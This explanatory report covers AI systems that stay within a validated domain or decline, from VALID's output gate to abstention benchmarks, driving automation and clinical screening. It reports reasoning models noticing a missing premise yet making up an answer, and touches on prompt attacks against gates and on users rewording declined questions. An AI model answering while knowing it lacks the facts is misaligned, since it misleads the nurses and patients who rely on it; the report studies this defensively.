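The setting k controls how far the two models may differ. With k = 2, the main model's average probability per token can be at most four (2²) times the guide's. If an answer exceeds this limit, the main model tries again. The system abstains after T failed attempts.

Suppose the main model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.5. If the guide gives each token 0.3, the ratio is about 1.7 and the answer passes. If the guide gives each token 0.01, perhaps because the answer is about tax fraud, the ratio is 50 and the answer fails.

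The guarantee follows from the test. The gate releases y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and the main model has at most T chances to write it. For every possible prompt, the system's probability of giving the answer y is therefore at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

For a 20-token sentence with k = 2, T = 1 and a guide probability of 0.01 per token, the bound is 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. If the guide probability is 0.4 per token instead, the bound is about 12,000. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound doesn't restrict the sentence, which is what the hospital wants for answers inside the domain.

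A clever prompt can't get around the bound because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to write a forbidden sentence, L(y | x) rises, G(y) stays the same and the gate rejects the sentence. The attacker can succeed only with prompts that leave the main model unlikely to write the sentence.

### One sentence is not the whole forbidden domain

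The bound of 10⁻²⁸ applies to one exact sequence of tokens, but there are many ways to explain tax fraud. To limit the chance of any forbidden answer, the hospital would have to add up the bounds for all of them. Suppose that 30 different tokens could fill each of the 20 positions and that the guide gives every one of them a probability of 0.01. The bounds for the 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible sequences add up to about 38, which doesn't limit the total probability because no probability can exceed 1.

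Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate this sum for a real domain, or even list every forbidden answer. Their domain certificate instead gives the largest bound for any single answer in a finite test set. It therefore doesn't cover forbidden answers outside the set, or limit the sum even for those inside it.

This matters when people use the certificate to estimate risk. The paper suggests that a bound of 10⁻⁹ could limit a service with ten requests per second to about one out-of-domain answer a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the calculation is right for one particular answer. For a set of 1,000 forbidden answers, the same bound allows up to about 315 a year.

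### What the limit costs in good answers

The largest experiment used Llama 3 8B as the main model and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from biomedical research. The forbidden answers came from general reading-comprehension questions. Used simply as a detector, VALID rejected 99% of the forbidden answers and only 1% of the medical ones at the best setting of k.

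A certificate requires a stricter setting. To bring the bound for every forbidden test answer down to 10⁻⁵, the gate had to reject 15% of good medical answers. The researchers also counted how often the main model chose the right option on a medical test and the gate accepted the reference answer:

| Largest bound for a forbidden answer | Medical test score |
|---|---|
| No gate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
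| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Giving the main model five attempts instead of one roughly halved the share of good answers rejected under most settings, while the bound grew only fivefold. Extra attempts help only if they differ, so they wouldn't help a system that always picks the most likely token.

These results come from fairly clear cases. Emde and colleagues removed ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which could be about geography or a disease, and concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens. Short answers are harder because the guide scores them without the question. A guide trained on tax advice would give "Once a year" the same probability whether the question was how often to file a tax return or how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first.

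The dose assistant would have this problem with the six-year-old. "Give 100 mg" looks like any other dose, so nothing would lead the guide to rate it as unlikely. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question, as in "Give this six-year-old 100 mg". Even then, a small guide may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite, such as "give" from "do not give". The researchers present VALID as a way to keep a model off forbidden subjects and do not claim that it makes answers on permitted subjects correct.

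### Guarantees, costs and who sets the scope

The four gates offer different protection and need different access:

| Method | What it judges | What it guarantees | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | The request | A limit on in-scope requests rejected | 1.5% more time per pass through the model | Activations |
| Feature transitions | The request | Nothing | A sparse autoencoder for each layer | Activations |
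| Trust the Typical | The request or the answer so far | No limit on errors | Up to 6% more time | Text only |
| VALID | The finished answer | A limit on the probability of each exact answer | A guide model and up to T answers | Token probabilities |

SCOPE's guarantee protects people with legitimate questions, and VALID's protects the hospital against attackers, but neither limits the share of out-of-scope questions that get an answer. A gate that accepted every request would satisfy SCOPE's guarantee, and a system that always abstained would satisfy VALID's. A hospital that rents a closed model may have to use a text-only gate, because the vendor may not even supply token probabilities. With VALID, nurses would see nothing until the whole answer was ready.

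In every case, people set the scope. Lei and colleagues' assistants have a written policy that anyone can read and dispute. The gates instead learn the scope from examples, so whoever chooses the examples draws the boundary, perhaps without noticing. Emde and colleagues advise operators to consider whether anyone would try to get content outside the domain and whether it could do harm. Instructions for tax fraud should be forbidden on both counts. A love poem is harmless, but an operator might forbid it because many people would request one at the operator's expense. Endless repetition of "The sky is blue" need not be forbidden, since it is harmless and people are unlikely to request it.

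A gate that sorts text by subject could keep out poems and tax advice, but the hospital would still need its written age rule. The medical text used to train a guide probably includes studies of children, so children's doses would look in-domain.

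## Do language models decline to answer when they should?

The hospital could rely less on gates if its assistant declined by itself whenever it would otherwise guess a dose. Language models often guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that models make such guesses because they can't learn some rare facts from their training text and because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know."

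### Facts that appear only once

A model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. It learns spelling from patterns that recur throughout the text, but it can learn a person's birthday only if the text contains it, because a birthday can't be inferred from other facts.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's errors when writing depend on how well it could tell true statements from false ones. In the simplest case, and leaving out some small terms,

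error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

where half of the statements to judge are true and half are random falsehoods. If somebody's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can only toss a coin when judging a date. It misjudges half of the statements, so the formula gives an error rate of nearly 100% when it writes a date. That makes sense, because a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

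To estimate how often a model lacks a fact, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting will be a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern people who appear just once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people who don't appear at all. With a probability of at least 99%,

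error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples that appear once, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With s = 0.20, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18%. With one million examples the bound falls to 8%, and with 1,000 it is below zero and so says nothing. The proof in the paper's supplement also describes a simple learner that comes close to the bound by memorising every birthday it sees and picking random dates for everyone else.

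In the proof, "I don't know" is a valid reply and can appear in the training text. But a model that imitates text will write "I don't know" only about as often as people did. A model that always wrote it would make no errors, but its δ would be large. False answers are therefore avoidable under the theorem, but later training has to remove them. The theorem doesn't explain every kind of error. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, yet models have often made them up, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

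### What a wrong answer should cost

Later training could teach a model to decline. But developers choose between models partly by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6 points out of 10) above "I don't know" (3 or 4).

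OpenAI gave an example in 2025 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model is slightly more accurate, so it ranks higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

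p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only when confidence exceeds a threshold t, the examiner therefore sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% sure then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure has an expected score of −0.2 and should decline. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. This is Chow's rule in different units. The hospital's 5% limit on the chance of a wrong dose corresponds to t = 0.95 and a penalty of 19.

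With a penalty of only 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −51, both below the 0 that a program would score by declining every question.

### Telling a model the penalty

Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the question as well, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. They tested this in February 2026 on four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its answers disagree. These are the average scores per question:

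| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers from every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring penalized wrong answers, the check raised every model's score. Telling the models about the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models declined more often as the stated threshold rose.

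The four models didn't decline often enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. A hospital that wrote "a wrong dose loses 19 points" into its system prompt would probably make its assistant more cautious, but it couldn't assume the assistant was at least 95% sure of the answers it still gave.

The experiment is stronger evidence for having a penalty than for telling the models about it. The check also raised all four scores when the models weren't told about the penalty of 1, and telling them added only another 0.02 to 0.05. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the instructions said there was no penalty, but the procedure there was different. It picked the better of two answers and never declined, so the gain came from a second attempt rather than from abstaining.

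A rerun of the 2025 comparison gives a better argument for telling models how their answers will be scored. It showed that the newer model, GPT-5-mini, had looked less accurate than o4-mini only because it declined more often. With ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the time and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the time and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

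### The leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, the highest score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 67, for Claude Fable 5.2.

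Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43, with 67% of the questions right, so 24% were wrong and 9% were neither. The questions have changed, and most models score lower on the new ones, but the figures suggest that the newer model improved mainly by getting more questions right, not by declining more often.

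The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is roughly 12/21, or 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A hypothetical model that got only half of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 4% would get 2% wrong and score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32. The hospital should prefer the second model for drug doses, unless it could make Claude Fable 5.2 decline more often.

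A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model declines when it should. The model in third place, at 8%, is the tiny LFM3-1.7B, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, ones it now declines, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%).

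Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when the models have no access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Leaderboards have begun to reward caution, but only slightly. In the October 2026 version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. A separate Artificial Analysis index takes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline. This is closer to Kalai and colleagues' goal of changing the well-known tests instead of adding new ones.

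### Questions with something missing

AA-Omniscience asks questions that have answers. Other questions have no definite answer, or none that follows from what the user has supplied. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six types, shown here with hypothetical questions about a drug:

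| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What will the drug cost in 2050? |
| False premise | Why does the drug cure baldness? (It doesn't.) |
| Stale | Is the drug in short supply this week? |
| Subjective | Does the syrup taste better than the tablets? |
| Underspecified context | The dose is 5 mg per kilogram. How much does this patient need? |
| Underspecified intent | How long does it last? (The effect or the open bottle?) |

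The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. They also kept the originals, so the test can show whether a model responds to the missing information or just declines problems of that kind. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what couldn't be answered, even if it gave a partial answer. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with people 88% of the time.

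Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer ranged from nearly all on one set of unknowable questions to nearly none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined to answer similar shares on average.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often made up the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer usually raised their accuracy but made them abstain less. In another series of models, the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention, which is broadly consistent with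 the incentive argument.

These models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and the 24% figure rests on only two pairs. But *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found the same problem in three newer models, the Qwen3 reasoning models it tested in November 2026, partly with questions from AbstentionBench. They solved 85–92% of the answerable problems but correctly declined only 47–54% of the unanswerable ones, and the smallest model declined the most. The Qwen3 models have at most eight billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading models, and AA-Omniscience tests only whether a model knows a fact. A hospital would therefore have to test for itself whether a current leading model notices a missing weight.

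### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the reasoning models they studied were capable of recognising the flaws in unanswerable questions but answered them anyway. They conclude that failing to see that something is missing is often not why models fail to decline.

Li and Gu describe a typical case in which a problem asks what a 36-minute payphone call costs. The problem gives a rate of 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but no rate for the first 16. A reasoning model often writes within a few sentences that this rate is missing, then assumes one and gives an exact price after thousands of tokens. Even after writing that a premise was missing, Qwen3-4B made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Li and Gu could also detect from the model's activations that a premise was missing.

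Li and Gu blame training that rewards final answers to solvable problems, which teaches a model to always give an answer. Consistent with this, Qwen3-4B declined 75% of the unanswerable problems, up from 47%, when they added two sentences telling it to answer if it could and otherwise abstain. The added sentences gave no hint about what was missing, so the model must already have been able to detect that many of these problems were unanswerable.

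This is a rare case where the written reasoning is more useful to an auditor than the answer. A simple program could search the reasoning for phrases such as "the rate is not given" and withhold any exact figure that follows. Liu and colleagues propose a similar method, which monitors whether the model has detected a flaw while it reasons and then intervenes before it answers. They report significantly more abstention with no loss of reasoning performance.

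### Training a model to decline

The usual way to teach abstention is to train a model on many labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions. A method called Abstain-R1 also rewards the model for naming the missing information, which in the payphone problem would be the rate for the first 16 minutes. This makes it harder for a model to do well by declining at random, and the user learns what to supply. For example, a nurse who reads "I need the patient's weight" can provide it without having to work out why the model declined.

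Li and Gu needed only the payphone problem. Their method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the two-sentence instruction and never changes. The student receives only the problem and writes 32 attempts at it. At each token, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token v:

D = Σᵥ student(v) × ln( student(v) / teacher(v) )

Suppose the student has just identified that the rate is missing. It assigns probability 0.8 to continuing with an assumption and 0.2 to stopping, while the teacher assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Then D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53. D is 0 where the two copies agree. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average of D, so it learns mostly where the instruction would have changed its probabilities. After ten rounds, the student behaves much as if it always had the instruction.

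The test contained 744 problems, some of them in pairs that differ only in whether a necessary fact is present:

| Model | Method | Answerable: solved | Answerable: wrongly declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| | Instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| | Training on 1,120 examples | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| | Training on one example | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
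| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.1% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| | Instruction | 90.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| | Training on 1,120 examples | 91.5% | 0.3% | 79.0% |
| | Training on one example | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

The gain carried over to history and graduate-level science. The trained models also wrote less than half as much about unanswerable problems, which saves computation. The gain disappeared when the researchers restored the missing rate before training, so the model was learning from the missing information and not from the arithmetic. Li and Gu report that the training left safety refusals intact, whereas steering a model's abstention through its activations can weaken them.

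One example isn't always enough. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did best after four rounds of training and then got worse. By the tenth round it declined 64% of unanswerable problems, compared with 70% with the instruction alone, so a developer would need to stop training early. The choice of example also matters, and nobody has a reliable way to make it yet. Li and Gu suggest picking the problem with the highest initial D. Among six problems they chose from the top, middle and bottom of that ranking, those with higher D led to better results. But the payphone problem, ranked 541st out of 599, beat all six.

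### The price of declining more often

Training Qwen3-4B on one example raised the share of unanswerable problems it declined by 39 percentage points and lowered the share of answerable problems it solved by 3.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from problems it wrongly declined. With two of the other training problems, the share of questions it wrongly declined rose to 6.5% and 6.8%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many questions are unanswerable. In Li and Gu's test, more than half were. Suppose a share u of a hospital's questions lack something essential, and that every wrong response counts the same. The training then helps only if

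39.1u > 3.5(1 − u)

which means that u must be above about 8%. Adding the instruction to every prompt costs only 0.3 points on answerable problems and gains 27.8 on the others, so it pays off once u is above about 1%. A hospital that already uses the instruction would benefit from replacing it with the training only if more than about 22% of its questions were unanswerable.

An invented dose is worse than an unnecessary call to the pharmacist, so the true break-even points are lower. If an invented dose is 20 times as bad, replacing the instruction breaks even at about 1.4%. The hospital can estimate u by having pharmacists read a few hundred of the nurses' past questions. It should count wrongly declined questions separately, because a single accuracy figure would not show them.

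This kind of training wouldn't necessarily help with the six-year-old. The nurse gave the age, the weight and the drug, so a model that has learned to look for gaps in a problem may find none, even though evidence about children is missing. Yax and colleagues instead trained models to predict their own accuracy, which is aimed at gaps in knowledge, but the models' predictions became less reliable on unfamiliar topics.

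## What happened where systems were held to a validated domain?

Chemical regulators, car makers and eye clinics have all tried to keep models within tested conditions. Their experience shows what happens after a system declines to answer or act, which tests of language models rarely measure.

### Chemistry: how far a compound lies from the tested ones

Regulators sometimes have to judge the toxicity of a chemical that nobody has tested. They can use a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model, which estimates toxicity from numerical descriptors such as a molecule's weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. The OECD (2004), an intergovernmental organisation, agreed on five principles for using such models in regulation. One is that a model should have a defined "domain of applicability", the field's term for something close to a validated domain, because QSAR models simplify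 and so are reliable only for certain chemical structures, properties and mechanisms of action. The OECD did not prescribe how to draw the domain's boundary and recommended further work on it.

One common way is the leverage test. Let x be a list containing the number 1 followed by a new compound's p descriptors, and let X be a table with one such row for each of the n compounds used to build the model. The new compound's leverage is

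h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The leverages of the original n compounds add up to p + 1, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual warning level is three times that average:

h* = 3(p + 1)/n

With 4 descriptors and 50 compounds, the average leverage is 0.10 and the warning level is 3 × 5/50 = 0.30. A new compound with a leverage of 0.12 is inside the domain, and one with 0.60 is outside. The test is closely related to the Mahalanobis detector because leverage grows with the squared Mahalanobis distance D² from the average compound. For 50 compounds, leverage h is roughly (1 + D²)/50, so the warning level corresponds to a D² of about 14.

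If the model is a linear regression and its assumptions hold, the typical size of its error on a new compound is s√(1 + h), where s is the ordinary scatter of the data and h is the compound's leverage. That is 1.05s at the average leverage, 1.14s at the warning level of 0.30 and 2s at a leverage of 3. By this formula, errors grow slowly and do not jump at the warning level, which marks where data become sparse rather than where the model starts to fail. But the formula assumes that the relationship found among the 50 compounds continues beyond them, where there are few measurements to check it. If a distant compound is toxic through a different mechanism, the error could be any size.

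Other methods draw the boundary elsewhere. A range check accepts a compound if each descriptor lies between the lowest and highest tested values. A nearest-neighbour check accepts it if at least one tested compound is similar enough. The three methods can easily disagree, as these hypothetical compounds show:

| New compound | Range check | Leverage | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in one descriptor and low in another that normally rises with it | Accept | Reject | Reject |
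| In an empty gap between a group of small molecules and a group of large ones | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Slightly heavier than the heaviest tested molecule, otherwise typical | Reject | Accept | Accept |

For the first compound, suppose there are only two descriptors, with a correlation of 0.9, and the compound is two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other. Its leverage is about 1.6, nine times the warning level of 0.18, although neither descriptor value is unusual by itself. A compound in the middle of the gap has almost the lowest possible leverage because it is close to the average of the two groups, even though it otherwise resembles neither.

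The OECD (2023) later added principles for judging individual predictions. A presentation hosted by ASCCT, a society for computational toxicology, lists them as correct input, a substance within the applicability domain, a reliable prediction and an outcome fit for its purpose. Being inside the domain is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Assessment can continue when a compound falls outside the domain. Instem's *Why applicability domain matters in quantitative structure activity relationship (QSAR) models* explains that chemists assessing whether a compound causes mutations can use the domain check to see when they may need further review or evidence, such as a laboratory test.

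Laboratory tests can also widen the domain. If chemists measure the toxicity of the compound with a leverage of 0.60 and add it to the original 50, its leverage falls to h/(1 + h), or 0.375. The warning level is now 15/51, or 0.294, so similar compounds are still outside the domain. After they add a second, nearly identical compound, the leverage is 0.273 and the warning level is 0.288, so similar compounds are inside. But leverage depends only on descriptors, so the two additions widen the domain equally whether the model had predicted their toxicity well or badly. The chemists therefore also have to compare its predictions with the measurements.

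### Driving: declared and enforced limits

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work, such as certain roads, weather, light and speeds. A manufacturer can declare these limits in a manual or enforce them in software. In the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board compared the two for Tesla's Autopilot. This is a partial automation system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At the time of the 2018 crash they investigated, the limits were:

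| Condition | What Tesla told drivers | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Use it on highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic | Worked on any road where it could detect lane markings |
| Speed | It limits your speed | Allowed up to 90 mph on divided roads and 5 mph over the detected limit on others |
| Attention | Keep your hands on the wheel and be ready to take over | Checked for a slight turning force on the wheel |

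Tesla's owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, but drivers still used it on unsuitable roads. In two fatal crashes in Florida, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, Teslas on Autopilot hit lorries crossing the road. At Delray Beach, more than 34 roads and driveways joined the highway within about five miles. The car was travelling at 68 mph, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked.

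After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers make their systems work only in the conditions they were built for. Five manufacturers described steps they were taking. Tesla did not formally respond, but told investigators that such limits don't apply to driver-assistance systems because the driver decides where to use them. Tesla's argument has some merit, since the driver is legally responsible and can see the road. But the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and points out that cars could already identify the type of road they were on. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had no plans to verify that manufacturers enforced their limits.

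Restricting Autopilot to certain types of road would not have prevented every crash. The 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, happened on a divided highway, although its lane markings were faded. Autopilot steered into the area between the main lanes and an exit, and the car hit a barrier at 71 mph. Investigators attributed the driver's lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a phone game.

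A system that can detect when it has left its domain, for instance by comparing its location with a map, also needs a fallback. In partial automation, the fallback is the driver. At higher levels, the car may ask a person to take over, and at the highest it must reach a safe state by itself. If Autopilot lacked usable camera data or sensed no hands on the wheel, it warned the driver, and if the driver ignored every warning, it stopped in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. In the conditions of the Mountain View crash, the first warning about hands came after three minutes without detected hands, and the car would have begun to stop 30 seconds later. At 65 mph, it would have travelled 3.8 miles by then. The car's fatal change of direction came less than six seconds before impact. Tesla later shortened the delays, but the NTSB judged that they were probably still too long to prevent most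 crashes.

Newer systems have other gaps. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise on interstate highways, the kind of road most manufacturers design these systems for. Each Ford hit a stationary vehicle in a traffic lane at night without braking. The crashes also show why stopping in lane is a poor fallback on a fast road. One of the cars was doing 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A camera monitored where the drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

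The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation that include maximum speeds. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations made to it and noted that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers. Shepardson also reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

### Retinal screening: what a rejected photograph costs

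Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to find the damage early. A deep-learning system from Google grades the photographs in real time and rejects those too poor to grade. Nurses can't make it grade a rejected image, so this limit is fully enforced. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use in eleven clinics in Thailand and found that its standards for image quality were poorly suited to conditions there.

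An *MIT Technology Review* article on the study by Beede and colleagues reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Engineers had trained it on high-quality scans, whereas the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The nurses told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected scans showed no disease and the extra appointments were unnecessary. They also lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs. A retake can give the system better information, but editing may get an image past the quality check without restoring any missing detail.

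Before the system arrived, nurses emailed photographs to specialists and usually had an answer within one to two weeks. The new procedure could be worse for patients whose images the system rejected, because they had to travel. Sending the rejected photographs to the same specialists might have spared some of them the trip.

Rejection rates also depend heavily on who takes the photographs and where. They ranged from 8% to 39% in a multisite study in Thailand, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In an American comparison reported by MDedge, a medical news outlet, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a trained photographer. A clinic that plans its staffing around a rejection rate from specialty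 clinics could have to refer about three times as many cases as it expects.

Accuracy figures don't show how many patients are referred because the system couldn't grade their images. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, found the system 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It also reports that 31.5% of patients needed a referral, but this figure combines disease, ungradable images and poor vision. A clinic would need separate figures to tell how many referrals came from successful screening and how many were a drawback of limiting the system to images it can grade.

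### Flagging unfamiliar tumours

Newer diagnostic systems try to recognise unfamiliar diseases as well as poor images. *New Framework Empowers AI to Recognize Its Own Limitations in Cancer Diagnosis* (Pkhakadze, October 2026) describes a system that signals uncertainty about unfamiliar cancer cases. The description matches TRUECAM, which researchers at Vanderbilt and in Hong Kong published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June, according to Vanderbilt's VUMC News.

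*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the TRUECAM paper, describes three additions to models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. One gives each slide an out-of-distribution score, another removes uninformative parts of the image, and the third uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible types. If the set contains both types, the system abstains and a pathologist decides. With a coverage target of 95%, one model with these additions abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than 4, while the original model misclassified 14. Some of that improvement came from better classification rather than abstention.

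The researchers then mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers. Without the out-of-distribution check, coverage fell to 47.8%, almost exactly as expected. Neither lung cancer type is a correct answer for the added patients, so coverage can be at most about half of 95%. But the best detector could catch 99% of the other cancers only by also rejecting 39% of the lung cancer cases.

Whether rejecting that many lung slides is acceptable depends on how common foreign slides are. If 10 of every 1,000 slides came from other cancers, the detector would reject about 386 lung slides to catch all or nearly all of the 10. Zhang and colleagues also warn that foreign cases in practice may differ from those used to set the threshold. They therefore added conformal risk control, which makes the system abstain more often to allow for the foreign slides it misses. This kept coverage close to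 95% across a wide range of mixtures in their tests.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, from 2022, reports on a system for prostate biopsies. With conformal prediction, the system made 1 error in 794 predictions, down from 14 without it, but flagged 175 predictions as unreliable. Pathologists would have had to review about 13 cases for each error avoided.

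A system can also try to detect rare diseases instead of abstaining. Dippel and colleagues tested models on uncommon changes in gut biopsies without training them specifically on those diseases. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* that the best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes, which are also the cases a pathologist would most want flagged.

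### Who takes over, and on whose authority

A pathologist who receives a flagged slide is in a good position to do better than the machine, because they have the whole slide and time to study it. A driver who has stopped paying attention is not, because they may have only a few seconds to understand the situation and act. Designers who rely on a human fallback should therefore test the handover itself, including how long people take to respond and how often they get the case right.

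The cases also differ in how much authority people had. Autopilot left drivers entirely free to choose the road, and they misused that freedom. The Thai system gave nurses no say over rejected images, even when they thought an eye looked healthy. But most of the nurses told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise disease but not tell how severe it was, so letting them overrule the system completely would have been risky too. A better arrangement might let a nurse record an opinion and send the image to a specialist, who could overrule the rejection.

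Organisations also need records of how often people use a system outside its validated domain. The NTSB asked Tesla for any analysis of drivers' habits with Autopilot, and Tesla's lawyers replied that it had none, although the company had collected a lot of driving data. Standard crash recorders usually did not record whether automation was active. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the lack of recording requirements as a safety problem. A hospital that logged only its AI assistant's answers would have a similar gap, because it could not tell which declined questions nurses had reworded until the assistant gave a dose.

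### Widening a domain after new tests

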